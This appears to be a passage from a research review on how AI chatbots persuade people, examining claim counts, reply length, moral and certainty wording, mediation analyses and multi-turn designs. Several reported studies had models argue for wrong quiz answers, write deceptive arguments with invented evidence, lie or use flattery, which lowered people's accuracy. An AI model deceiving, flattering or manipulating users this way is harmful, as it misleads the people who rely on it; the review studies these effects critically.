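### Slowing the AI down

Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. In the second study, the researchers made some of the AIs match the debaters' length and speed, with replies of about 55 words after about 92 seconds. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI became 4.2 points less persuasive (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7).

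This shows that the AI's advantage depended on producing so much text so quickly, but not why. The slowed AI made fewer claims, wrote shorter messages and kept people waiting for a minute and a half, which also gave them time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the number of claims as the explanation, partly because slowing the AI reduced ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned by about 12 points each, but ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only 6 or 7. The number of claims was also more closely related to persuasion than the number of words when the researchers entered both into the same statistical model. Neither finding separates the causes, since a long message can seem better argued because it is long. An experiment that separated them would have to vary claims, length and delay independently, for instance with long replies that contain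 only three facts, or short, dense ones that arrive at once.

The coached debaters' results are a reason to doubt that the number of claims fully explains persuasiveness. Coaching raised their number of claims by 54 per cent, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they made only about 4.6 afterwards. The slowed AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters either chose better claims or did something else well that counting claims does not measure.

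The loss of 4.2 points from removing 25 claims is also smaller than the 7.5 points implied by the earlier slope of 0.30 points per claim. It equals 0.17 points per claim, which suggests that later claims add less than earlier ones. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but the same pattern appears within the 2025 research. In its third study, the information instruction added 17.5 claims and 2.81 points relative to the plain one, or 0.16 points per claim. In the second conversation of the first study, it added only 6.4 claims but gained 0.41 points per claim. A model that must be brief can also keep its best facts and drop the rest, which by itself would make the last 25 claims add less per claim than the first 12.

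The researchers give three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the case. More claims might raise the chance that one of them is the argument a particular person is most receptive to. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them, which is the peripheral route in the elaboration likelihood model.

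If making more claims raises the chance that one of them will persuade the listener, that would help explain why personal data add so little. Someone who can make only one argument about fuel duty needs to know whether the listener worries about rural buses or the climate, but a chatbot that makes 37 claims can cover both. This would be another reason to expect personal data to matter more when a chatbot has to be brief.

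The suggestion that people merely count arguments fits another finding. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). In these conversations, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. But this doesn't prove that participants weren't thinking, because a person can weigh a claim carefully and still not notice that it is false.

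### Whether moral arguments are weak

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think that moral arguments persuade better than the result for moral reframing alone might suggest. The researchers built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from duty, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from consequences, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall result.

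Participants discussed 20 dilemmas about causing harm. In half of them, the harm would bring a greater benefit, so the two views conflict. In the other half the benefit was too small to justify the harm on either view. This design lets researchers estimate two separate tendencies from a person's answers. In the standard version of the method, if r₁ is the share of harmful acts she rejects when the benefit is small and r₂ the share she rejects when it is large, then

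consequences score = r₁ − r₂

duty score = r₂ / (1 − consequences score)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with small benefits and five of the ten with large ones scores 0.4 for consequences and 0.83 (0.5/0.6) for duty. The two scores can move separately, which would be impossible if the researchers only counted how often that person approved of harm.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each chatbot strengthened the tendency its arguments were based on and did not change the other. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their duty scores and by 0.98 in their consequences scores. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

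The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, the duty chatbot raised duty scores by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered consequences scores by 0.75. The consequences chatbot raised consequences scores by 0.67 and did not significantly change duty scores.

These are large effects, but people were judging the same dilemmas they had just discussed. They may have adopted the chatbot's answers to particular cases without changing their general principles, and the follow-up used the same cases. The second experiment also asked about 11 new policies, such as compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination, which the chatbots had not mentioned. Lyu and colleagues report that the duty chatbot made people less willing to vote for all 11 by raising their duty scores, whereas the consequences chatbot had no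 such effect on any of them. This result comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. It relies on the assumption that nothing else explains why people with high duty scores oppose new policies, which random assignment to a chatbot does not guarantee.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that also changed people's moral judgements. The 53 participants discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements, and four with a chatbot that had no such aim. Their judgements moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, only for the scenarios they had discussed with the persuasive chatbot. The shift was still present two weeks later, but it did not extend to how severely they wanted to punish the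 act.

Both studies show that a chatbot can change moral judgements when the issue is a moral one. Neither compared moral arguments with factual ones, so they don't show that moral arguments are stronger. In the British study, one of the three questions participants answered about a policy was whether it would have good consequences. Facts about consequences address that question more directly than appeals to loyalty or fairness do.

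The moral-reframing instruction also had disadvantages unrelated to the strength of moral appeals. It made the chatbot spend part of a short conversation asking about values before it argued, and deep canvassing, which also began with questions, did even worse. The conversations contained few facts, although a moral argument can include them. The comparison chatbot was also free to use moral appeals where they seemed likely to help. The result therefore shows that making a model rely mainly on values makes it less persuasive, but we can infer little from it about whether a moral point would strengthen a case already full of evidence.

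Hackenburg and colleagues stress that they tested these strategies only as language models carry them out, and that people might use them better. The later contest with human persuaders provides a little evidence on this. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied more on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have turned to stories and questions with the people who were hardest to convince.

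## Text analyses of moral and epistemic vocabulary

Instructing a chatbot to tell stories or present facts changes too much at once to show how particular words affect persuasion. Many researchers therefore count certain kinds of words in messages that people or models have already written, and look for a link to how persuasive the messages are. They have concentrated on moral vocabulary, which presents something as right or wrong, and epistemic vocabulary, which signals how certain a claim is.

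### Scoring a text

Most counts of moral words rely on moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the values behind people's moral judgements. *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (2025) lists five foundations with their negative counterparts: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. A program looks up every word of a text in a dictionary that assigns words to these categories, so that "protect" might count towards care and "traitor" towards betrayal. Researchers report either the number of such words per text or their share of all words. The share is the safer measure because longer texts tend to contain more words of every kind.

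Sentiment scores also come from a dictionary. The program adds points for positive words and subtracts points for negative ones. A text full of both can therefore score zero, just like a text with no emotional words.

For readability, researchers often use the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

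*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measures expressed certainty with three word lists from earlier linguistic research. Hedges express caution ("perhaps", "probably"), boosters express a high degree ("very", "deeply"), and maximisers express the highest degree ("completely", "totally"). The paper reports each as a rate per 100 words.

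Here are two versions of an argument for opening a library on Sundays:

- Cautious: "Perhaps the library should open on Sundays. People who work weekdays could then visit, and the cost is probably low."
- Emphatic: "The library absolutely must open on Sundays. Excluding people who work weekdays is deeply unfair, and the cost is negligible."

Each has 20 words in two sentences, so one word counts as 5 per 100 words. The sentiment row assumes a dictionary that scores "unfair" as −2 and every other word here as zero.

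| Measure | Cautious | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 100 words | 20 | 0 |
| Boosters per 100 words | 0 | 5 |
| Maximisers per 100 words | 0 | 5 |
| Moral words per 100 words | 0 | 5 |
| Sentiment | 0 | −2 |
| Reading grade | 6.0 | 9.6 |

The cautious version has 30 syllables, or 1.5 per word, so its estimated grade is 3.9 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 6.0. The emphatic version has 36 syllables, or 1.8 per word, which raises the estimated grade by three and a half years, although the sentences are equally long.

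The example also shows where word lists go wrong. Two of the four words counted as hedges in the cautious version express no doubt, since "should" states what the library ought to do and "could" states what its visitors would be able to do. "Must" sounds certain but appears on none of the lists. "Unfair" raises a different problem. Moral words usually change what a text claims, and this one adds an accusation that the cautious version doesn't make.

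Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of boosters includes very common words with many other uses, such as "so", "right" and "well". Their list of eight maximisers includes "ultimately" but not "definitely", even though they give "definitely" as an example of a maximiser. They therefore did not count the word when one of their chatbots urged a participant to "definitely go with false".

Moral dictionaries have a similar problem with context. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) analyses messages from an AI seller in a simulated buying game. The most common care words were "protect", "safe", "secure" and "risk", which in a sales message may refer only to the buyer's money. About half of the messages labelled as care were honest advice not to buy. A researcher who compared care words with sales without reading the messages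 might conclude that appeals to care discourage purchases.

### Moral words in model-written arguments

Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, applied several of these measures to data from an experiment at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The experiment used 56 claims, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. Participants rated a claim, read an argument for it, and rated it again. He analysed 1,251 responses: 672 from people who had read an argument by Claude 3 Opus, 522 from people who had read one by a human, and 57 from a control group.

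| Average per argument | Claude 3 Opus | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Reading grade | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| Perplexity | 111.4 | 102.7 |
| Positive moral words | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Negative moral words | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Sentiment | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Perplexity measures variety of vocabulary. If pᵢ is the share of a text taken up by word i, then

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A text that used 100 different words equally often would have a perplexity of 100.

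Claude's arguments were harder to read than human arguments and contained about 22 per cent more moral words, both positive and negative, but the sentiment scores were almost identical. Anthropic had used four prompts, which asked for a compelling case, expert rhetoric, logical reasoning or a deceptive argument with invented evidence. Claude used more moral words than the human writers under all four, but the difficulty of the text depended on the prompt. Under the expert-rhetoric prompt, the reading grade was no higher than for human arguments.

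The comparison has two weaknesses. Carrasco-Farré counted moral words per text instead of per 100 words, so longer texts could account for some of the gap. He also seems to have counted each text three times, once for every person who read it. Four prompts and 56 claims make 224 model-written arguments, and 672 is three times that number. Every word frequency he reports is also a multiple of three ("suffering" appears 111 times in Claude's arguments and 9 times in the human ones). Counting each text once would widen his confidence intervals by a factor of √3, or about 73 per cent. The difference in total moral words would still be significant, at 2.2 per text with an interval from about 0.9 to 3.5, but most of the differences on single foundations, including care, would not.

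Anthropic's researchers had found the two kinds of argument about equally persuasive. Carrasco-Farré concludes that people and models achieve the same result by different means, but the data are equally consistent with style having no effect. If neither moral words nor long sentences affect readers, arguments of similar quality will be equally persuasive whatever their style. The result would also be the same if moral words added 2 points of persuasion and difficult prose took 2 away, or if moral words helped but Claude's reasons were worse. Carrasco-Farré says such effects might cancel out and warns against reading his results as causal.

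A more informative analysis would compare Claude's arguments for the same claim and test whether those with more moral words changed opinions more. With only three readers per text, the estimate would be very imprecise.

### Paid persuaders and emphatic words

Liu and colleagues tried to explain a difference in persuasiveness that they found in an experiment with 1,242 people recruited online. They assigned 888 people to take a quiz of ten two-option questions and the other 354 to act as persuaders. Some questions were trivia, some asked for short-term forecasts, and others included an invented option, such as whether the Incas or the non-existent "Shiamesh" had no written language. Quiz takers worked alone, chatted with a human persuader, or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they earned a bonus for correct answers. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue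 for the right or wrong answer. They paid the human persuaders for success.

The main outcome was compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader argued for. It averaged 67.5 per cent with Claude and 59.9 per cent with human persuaders, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). Claude's lead was 3.5 points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. This lead shrank as the quiz went on. People who worked alone got 70 per cent of the questions right. Misleading advice from a human reduced that to 62 per cent, and misleading advice from Claude reduced it to 55 per cent.

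Claude's style differed from the human persuaders' in almost every respect. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with their 14, and its reading grade was 8.2, compared with 3.5. Relative to message length, people used hedges roughly 40 per cent more often than the models. Claude used more maximisers than people did but fewer boosters.

To find out which of these differences mattered, Liu and colleagues used a mediation analysis, like the one that linked duty scores to opposition to new policies. Let a be how much more of some feature Claude's messages contain than human ones. Let b be the change in compliance associated with one more unit of that feature, when the type of persuader stays the same. The part of the effect that passes through the feature is a × b, and the rest is called the direct effect:

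total effect = direct effect + a × b

Claude used 0.15 more maximisers per 100 words (a), and each additional maximiser per 100 words was associated with 10.4 points more compliance (b). The product of the two is about 1.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.8 to 2.8), or a fifth of Claude's lead. Neither hedges nor boosters predicted compliance.

Claude wrote roughly 700 words over a whole quiz, so a difference of 0.15 per 100 words is about one extra "totally" or "completely" in ten questions. A single word is unlikely to have had much influence, but it might be a sign of a more assertive manner overall.

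Length may matter more than the paper's emphasis on maximisers suggests. Liu and colleagues analysed five features at once and split the total effect of 7.9 points into 4.8 through the number of words, 1.4 through maximisers, almost nothing through boosters, hedges and sentiment, and a direct effect of 1.7. The estimate for length was more than three times the one for maximisers, but it was not significant (its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9). It was probably so imprecise because Claude wrote about five times as much as people did, which left few human and AI chats of similar length to compare.

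### Why a mediation analysis can mislead

Random assignment guarantees that the persuader caused the difference in wording (a), but not that the wording caused the difference in compliance (b), because the number of maximisers each quiz taker saw was not randomised. The estimate of b comes from comparing chats with more maximisers to chats with fewer, and these may differ in other ways.

Compliance can lead to emphatic wording, for example. In one chat that Liu and colleagues print, from a follow-up study with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, a quiz taker says she also thinks the answer is false, and the model then replies that the alternative is "totally made up". The maximiser "totally" came after her agreement, so it could not have caused it, but the analysis counts the word as evidence that maximisers persuade.

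The questions could have a similar effect. Quiz takers accepted about 89 per cent of Claude's right answers and 46 per cent of its wrong ones. If persuaders write more emphatically when they are right, quiz takers who happened to receive more honest advice would see more maximisers and comply more, even if the words had no influence. To remove this problem, an analysis would have to adjust for the share of honest advice.

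The same doubt applies to flattery. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied persuasive chats about reasoning questions and found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. Flattery may have helped to persuade people, but it is also easier to praise someone who is already changing their mind.

Liu and colleagues caution that word counts ignore how the words were used, and that maximisers may be a proxy for an unmeasured feature. Their follow-up study supports this caution. DeepSeek used maximisers more often than Claude did, yet its overall compliance rate was not significantly higher than that of the human persuaders from the first study. The mediation analysis again estimated a positive effect of maximisers, of about 1.6 points, but this was offset by a negative direct effect of 4.6 points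 from unknown features of DeepSeek's messages.

### Less emphatic AI against expert persuaders

The contest between AI and tournament winners, debaters and canvassers is a stricter test of whether maximisers gave AI its advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer maximisers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for all three did not reduce AI's lead, but adjusting for the number of factual claims made the lead indistinguishable from zero.

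These adjustments are also correlational, so they do not rule out that AI would have been even more persuasive if it had used more emphatic words. But a feature that AI uses less than people do cannot explain why AI persuades more, unless that feature makes arguments less persuasive. Both studies found that AI hedges less, which may help explain its advantage, but neither linked the two.

The difference in tasks might explain why maximisers predicted success in one study but couldn't account for AI's lead in the other. A quiz taker who doesn't know whether an answer is right has good reason to look for signs that the other person knows. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on this "confidence heuristic", the tendency to treat confident speakers as knowledgeable. Participants who discussed government policy usually had opinions of their own and received dozens of claims to consider, so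 a confident tone may have mattered less to them. The studies also used different models and instructions, and any of these differences could be responsible.

### Arguments on ChangeMyView

The ChangeMyView forum, where users mark replies that changed their minds, provides evidence from outside experiments. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, used trained classifiers instead of word lists to search the forum's political and social discussions for nine social signals, such as conveying knowledge, expressing trust in the other person and pointing out similarities. The odds that a reply conveyed knowledge were 84 per cent higher among successful human replies than among unsuccessful ones, and the odds that it pointed out similarities were 58 per cent higher.

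The researchers then had Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, all fairly early models, write replies to the same posts. Nearly every model reply expressed trust, often by opening with "I understand your perspective", whereas trust was the second-rarest signal in successful human replies. The models' replies were also less likely than successful human replies to convey knowledge or similarity, the two signals most closely associated with changing a person's mind.

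Crowdworkers who compared 100 pairs of replies nevertheless tended to find GPT-3.5 persuasive. In 83 per cent of pairs, the majority judged its reply more likely to change the poster's view than a human reply that had in fact changed it. Their preference was about the same whether the human reply relied on knowledge or on trust. However, the crowdworkers were guessing how a stranger would react, and nobody showed the models' replies to the original posters, so the comparison measures only how persuasive a reply looks. Style can strongly affect such judgements. In an earlier experiment, people rated GPT-4's answers to moral questions above those written by undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a response to that experiment, attributes the apparent superiority of GPT-4's answers to their style.

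Dönmez and Falenska build on a 2023 simulation by Breum and colleagues, who had Llama 2 write arguments about climate change that conveyed particular social signals. Human judges and AI agents both gave the highest ratings to arguments that combined knowledge with trust, support and status, and the human judges found knowledge especially convincing. The finding about knowledge fits the later evidence about facts, but it too is based on ratings.

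Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Argues Differently*, compared the quality and language of human and AI arguments on the forum. The AI arguments were closer to a textbook ideal, being well justified, explicitly respectful and positive in tone. They also expressed more emotion, particularly trust and anticipation, whereas Carrasco-Farré found no difference in sentiment. The two results are compatible because Carrasco-Farré's sentiment score subtracts negative words from positive ones and does not measure how much emotion a text contains.

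Results on vocabulary also seem to conflict. Carrasco-Farré found more variety in AI text, using perplexity, whereas Dönmez and colleagues found less, using the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words). Text length could explain both results. A longer text contains more different words, which raises perplexity, but it also repeats more words, which lowers the type-token ratio.

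The linguistic differences were so consistent that Dönmez and colleagues could use them to detect AI-written replies very effectively. This consistency also makes it hard to explain AI's persuasiveness from its wording. If AI text is more respectful, longer and less hedged than human text, and also more persuasive, then each of these features will be associated with persuasion when the two are compared, even if it has no effect.

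One remedy is to compare messages by the same kind of author on the same subject. Chen and colleagues could do this because they collected pairs of human replies to the same post. They also left out replies that succeeded only after further discussion. They found that people favoured confidently worded replies, and differences in topic or in how open-minded the poster was cannot explain this result. But people who write confidently may also know more, and pairing does not separate the effect of wording from that of argument quality.

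### Randomising expressed certainty

Researchers can separate the effect of wording from that of content by having people read the same content in different wordings. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) did this in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. In their study, 304 Americans each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response. A language model wrote a response in a neutral tone, then produced a hedged version, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and an emphatic one, with phrases such as "undoubtedly", without changing the content. The researchers also varied how many facts, statistics and sources the response contained.

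| Wording | Average shift towards the AI's position (points) | Responses after which people moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 22.7% |
| Neutral | 15.6 | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 17.5% |

Neutral and emphatic wording both moved people significantly further than hedged wording. Neutral wording also made them more likely to switch sides, while emphatic wording did not. The 2.4-point gap between neutral and emphatic wording is only about two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that emphasis backfires, but better evidence that it does not help much. Wording had a larger effect on people whose initial beliefs were weak.

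On this evidence, AI might gain something by hedging less than people do, but little by adding words such as "undoubtedly". In the researchers' statistical model, neutral wording added 5.8 points relative to hedged wording, which is comparable to the 3.7 points that a more detailed response added relative to a brief one.

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" conveys information as well as style. It means that the answer may be wrong, so it is reasonable to give the answer less weight. Wu and colleagues describe three earlier studies that fit this interpretation. In one, people were more likely to check an answer when the AI expressed uncertainty. In another, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. In the third, people trusted an AI more and performed better with it when it expressed a suitable degree of uncertainty than when it sounded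 very unsure or too confident.

Wu and colleagues tested single responses, not conversations, and their phrases, such as "I can confidently say", are not the maximisers that Liu and colleagues counted. An experiment could test maximisers directly in conversations. A chatbot would write its reply as usual, and a program would then insert or delete words such as "absolutely" before the participant saw the reply. The claims and the waiting time would stay the same, and the length would barely change. Detecting a difference of 1 point would again take about 2,260 people per version.

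None of the studies described here tests moral wording in the same way. The moral-reframing instruction changed the whole conversation, and the chatbots that argued from duty gave different reasons from those that argued from consequences. Researchers would have to write pairs of messages with the same facts and recommendation, such as "closing on Sundays keeps out people who work" and "closing on Sundays is unfair to people who work". Because the second sentence adds a judgement, they would also need a version that expresses the judgement in non-moral terms, such as "closing on Sundays is a bad arrangement for people who work". If "unfair" persuaded more people than "a bad arrangement", the moral vocabulary would be the likely cause.

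## What happens during a single conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a conversation persuades more than a text by the same model. Some participants in the large British study read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model moved them by 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.60. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41 and 52 per cent, although 2.94 is 48 per cent of 6.1.

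Argyle and colleagues found no such gain, since GPT-4's six-turn argument did about as well as its static messages. Their studies could easily have been too small to detect one, because a gain of 41 to 52 per cent on effects as small as theirs would have been only 1 to 2 points. The number of turns probably doesn't explain the difference, because the British conversations averaged seven. The models differed, and so did the amount of new material. GPT-4's main arguments overlapped heavily across Argyle's treatments, whereas seven replies from GPT-4o probably contained far more information than a 200-word message could. The British gain may therefore come from people reading more arguments, and not from the exchange itself.

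*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) also found no advantage for conversation over reading. Its 200 participants answered five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax fatty food. They then either discussed the questions with a person or GPT-4 on the messaging app Telegram, or read a paragraph about each question written by a person or GPT-4. People changed 19.2 per cent of their answers after talking to GPT-4 and 18.4 per cent after reading its paragraphs. With 50 people per condition, that difference has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a gain as large as the British one.

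The study also had no control group that answered twice without seeing any arguments in between, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation in people's answers. GPT-4 argued for randomly chosen opinions, which often matched the participant's own. A second model shortened each of GPT-4's chat messages to suit the participant's style, so the conversations may have contained little more information than the paragraphs.

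*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) studied people discussing dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, none of which had a recommendation to promote. The comparison group read a fixed AI-written answer in the same interface, under the same "AI assistant" label, with the text box disabled. This improves on the usual comparison because it keeps everything about the setting constant except the exchange, but a conversation can still contain more text than the fixed answer. Researchers could remove that difference by showing each reader everything the chatbot had said in someone else's conversation. If talking still persuaded more than reading, the advantage would have to come from taking part or from replies that fitted the person.

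### Conversation in the 2025 meta-analysis

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, examined whether AI does better against human persuaders in conversation than in static messages. They pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI and people were about equally persuasive, with a gap of 0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). But the estimates varied much more than chance would predict, so the researchers looked for study features that might explain why.

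When the researchers considered format alone, AI's persuasiveness relative to people was 0.05 standard deviations lower in static messages than in conversation, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.525). When they also adjusted for the AI model and the subject, the difference grew to 0.49 standard deviations (0.22 to 0.77).

The larger figure rests on very little evidence. Only GPT-4 models were tested in both formats, and their conversations were about politics while their static messages were about health. The published coefficients imply that GPT-4 did 0.27 standard deviations worse in the health messages than in the political conversations. The other 0.22 is an adjustment for subject, based mainly on older GPT-3 models, which did better on health than on politics. The analysis assumes that GPT-4 would also do better on health. Hölbling and colleagues warn that a model with so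 many factors and only 12 estimates may be fitting noise. Even a reliable result would show only that conversation helps AI more than it helps people, not how much more persuasive AI is in conversation than in static text.

### Asking for an opinion after every message

Most researchers measure opinion before and after a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) also measured it during the conversation, asking participants to rate a proposition from 0 to 100 after every message from GPT-5. They analysed 255 completed conversations with Americans, of which 149 lasted four turns. In the other 106, which lasted two to ten turns, people discussed a decision in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job. GPT-5 argued against whichever side the person leaned towards, in messages of at most 300 characters,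 and was allowed to lie.

GPT-5 persuaded people on general and personal topics, in writing and in speech. In each case, opinions moved significantly further than in a control group that discussed something unrelated, though that group had only nine people.

The evidence on how opinions changed during a conversation comes from 84 people who discussed a single proposition, "Social media are making people stupid." An algorithm sorted them into two groups by how their ratings changed. One group of 44 people hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position. The other 40 people moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back and settled about 44 points closer than they started. The average shift of about 23 points across all 84 people describes neither group well.

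These may not be two distinct kinds of people. The researchers set the algorithm to find two groups, so it would have split people in two even if their reactions varied smoothly. People who initially agreed more strongly with the proposition were more likely to be in the group that moved a lot, perhaps because GPT-5 argued against their position and their ratings had further to fall. Some of the drift back could also be noise, because people with an unusually large early change are more likely to be put in that group, and a less extreme rating usually follows such a change.

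A before-and-after design would have shown that some people moved much further than others, provided the researchers looked beyond the average, but it would have missed the drift back. This matters when researchers want to know which message worked, because a chatbot that persuades someone with its first message and then loses some of that effect can end up with the same result as one that gains a little each time. Averages can also hide movement away from the chatbot's position. Of the 93 conversations that Wei and colleagues analysed, 37 ended with the participant closer to that position, 12 with the participant further from it and 44 with no change.

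Moore and colleagues also had a model score GPT-5's messages for three classical kinds of appeal: logos (reasoning), pathos (emotion) and ethos (the speaker's own credibility). Ethos includes claims like "an ER doctor told me", which a chatbot has to make up. In the 32 written conversations on standard topics, people moved less when GPT-5 relied more on ethos (p = 0.048), and they found the same pattern in 750 debates from Salvi and colleagues' study (p = 0.031). Reasoning and emotion had no clear association with persuasion in either set. However, among the 84 people who discussed social media, those who received more emotional messages were more likely to be in the group that moved a lot.

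These are correlations, like the links between word counts and persuasion. The persuader may have been reacting to the listener, for instance by stressing its credibility to someone who already doubted it.

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), a study of transcripts, places persuasion later in the conversation. It used GPT-4.1 to identify the turn in which persuasion occurred in 156 conversations from two datasets. In one dataset this was usually the last turn or two, and in the other it was spread across the middle and later turns. These results are compatible with people changing their minds earlier, since a transcript shows only when they say they agree. A conversation may also end because one side has given in, which would automatically put persuasion in the last turn.

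Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people who are asked for repeated ratings may try to appear consistent, and that each request reminds them that someone is trying to change their mind. Researchers could measure the effect of repeated ratings by asking half of the participants after every message and the other half only at the start and end.

### Why the number of turns is not a dose

In the British study, people could leave after two turns or continue for up to ten. Comparing those who left early with those who stayed does not isolate the effect of extra turns, because people chose how long to talk, and their reasons for staying may also affect how far their views moved.

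Comparing long conversations with short ones can be misleading when people choose when to leave. Suppose 100 open-minded people each move 12 points in the first two turns, enjoy the conversation and stay for eight more, but move no further. Another 100 people are irritated, move 2 points and leave after two turns. The ten-turn conversations will appear six times as persuasive as the two-turn ones, although the last eight turns had no effect. Conversely, if people leave as soon as they are convinced and the stubborn ones stay to argue, long conversations will look useless even if every turn helps.

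In general, let Y₂ and Y₁₀ be the shifts a person would show after two and after ten turns. The observed difference between the people who stayed for ten and those who left after two is

average of (Y₁₀ − Y₂) among those who stayed + (average Y₂ among those who stayed − average Y₂ among those who left)

The first part is the effect of the extra turns on the people who stayed. The part in the last brackets is the difference that already existed after two turns, and it accounts for all 10 points in the example. Adjusting for initial opinions does not reliably remove this difference, because two people who both start at 40 can differ in how willing they are to listen.

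Researchers can solve this problem by randomly assigning people to stop after two, five or ten turns. Neither the participant nor the chatbot should know the limit in advance, so that the first two turns are the same in every group. Everyone would rate the policy as soon as their conversation ended, and the researchers would count people who left early as part of their assigned group. Under the earlier sample-size assumptions, detecting a 1-point difference between any two of the three groups would take about 6,800 people in total.

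If the chatbot were told how many turns it had, the experiment would instead help a campaigner decide how long to make conversations. The campaigner would want a chatbot that plans for the time available, and one with only two turns might put its best facts first. Longer conversations also contain more claims. To separate the effect of more claims from the effect of more turns, a further group could receive in two long replies the same claims that others receive in ten short ones.

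No published trial with human participants seems to have randomised the number of turns in this way. Han and colleagues came closest, running six-turn debates in which one of five models tried to persuade a simulated listener and a judge model scored the debate after every turn. Every debate ran to six turns, so early exits couldn't distort the comparison. The stronger models' scores kept rising, while the weaker models' scores levelled off sooner. Smaller models tended to repeat themselves. Scores for how well the persuader adapted to the listener stopped rising earlier than scores for persuasion. But all these scores are a model's judgements of simulated listeners, which can't get bored during a long conversation as people can.

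### Arguing back

A long conversation also gives people more chances to object, but they may not use those chances if they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued for the opposite of the participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

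Tomaino's explanation is that people argue partly to change the other person's mind, and see little point in trying to change a machine's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said that AI had no real opinions or that its position was hard-coded.

The experiments on conspiracy theories point the other way, since Boissin and colleagues found that belief fell by about as much whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an expert. Those who thought it was an AI wrote in slightly simpler and less varied language, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, possibly because they put less effort into the exchange. Perhaps the label matters most when people have not prepared a case. Someone with no strong views on exercise has to decide whether objecting is worth the trouble, whereas the conspiracy believers had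 written down their evidence before the conversation. Calling the human partner an expert could also have offset the effect, because people may argue less with experts too. The elaboration likelihood model suggests testing whether the AI label helps weak arguments more than strong ones, as it should if people argue less because they are thinking less.

Resistance can also grow during a session. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice about 13 percentage points more often than human advice on the first question. The human persuaders' influence did not change over the quiz, but Claude's fell by about 1 point per question, which would leave a lead of roughly 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points above the human persuaders and lost 0.8 points per question.

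Most of the decline came from misleading advice. Compliance fell by 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for wrong answers, but by only 0.45 points, which was not significant, when it argued for right ones. Quiz takers seem to have learned from noticing that Claude was misleading them. After they stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their compliance dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. Compliance hardly changed after the same experience with a human persuader.

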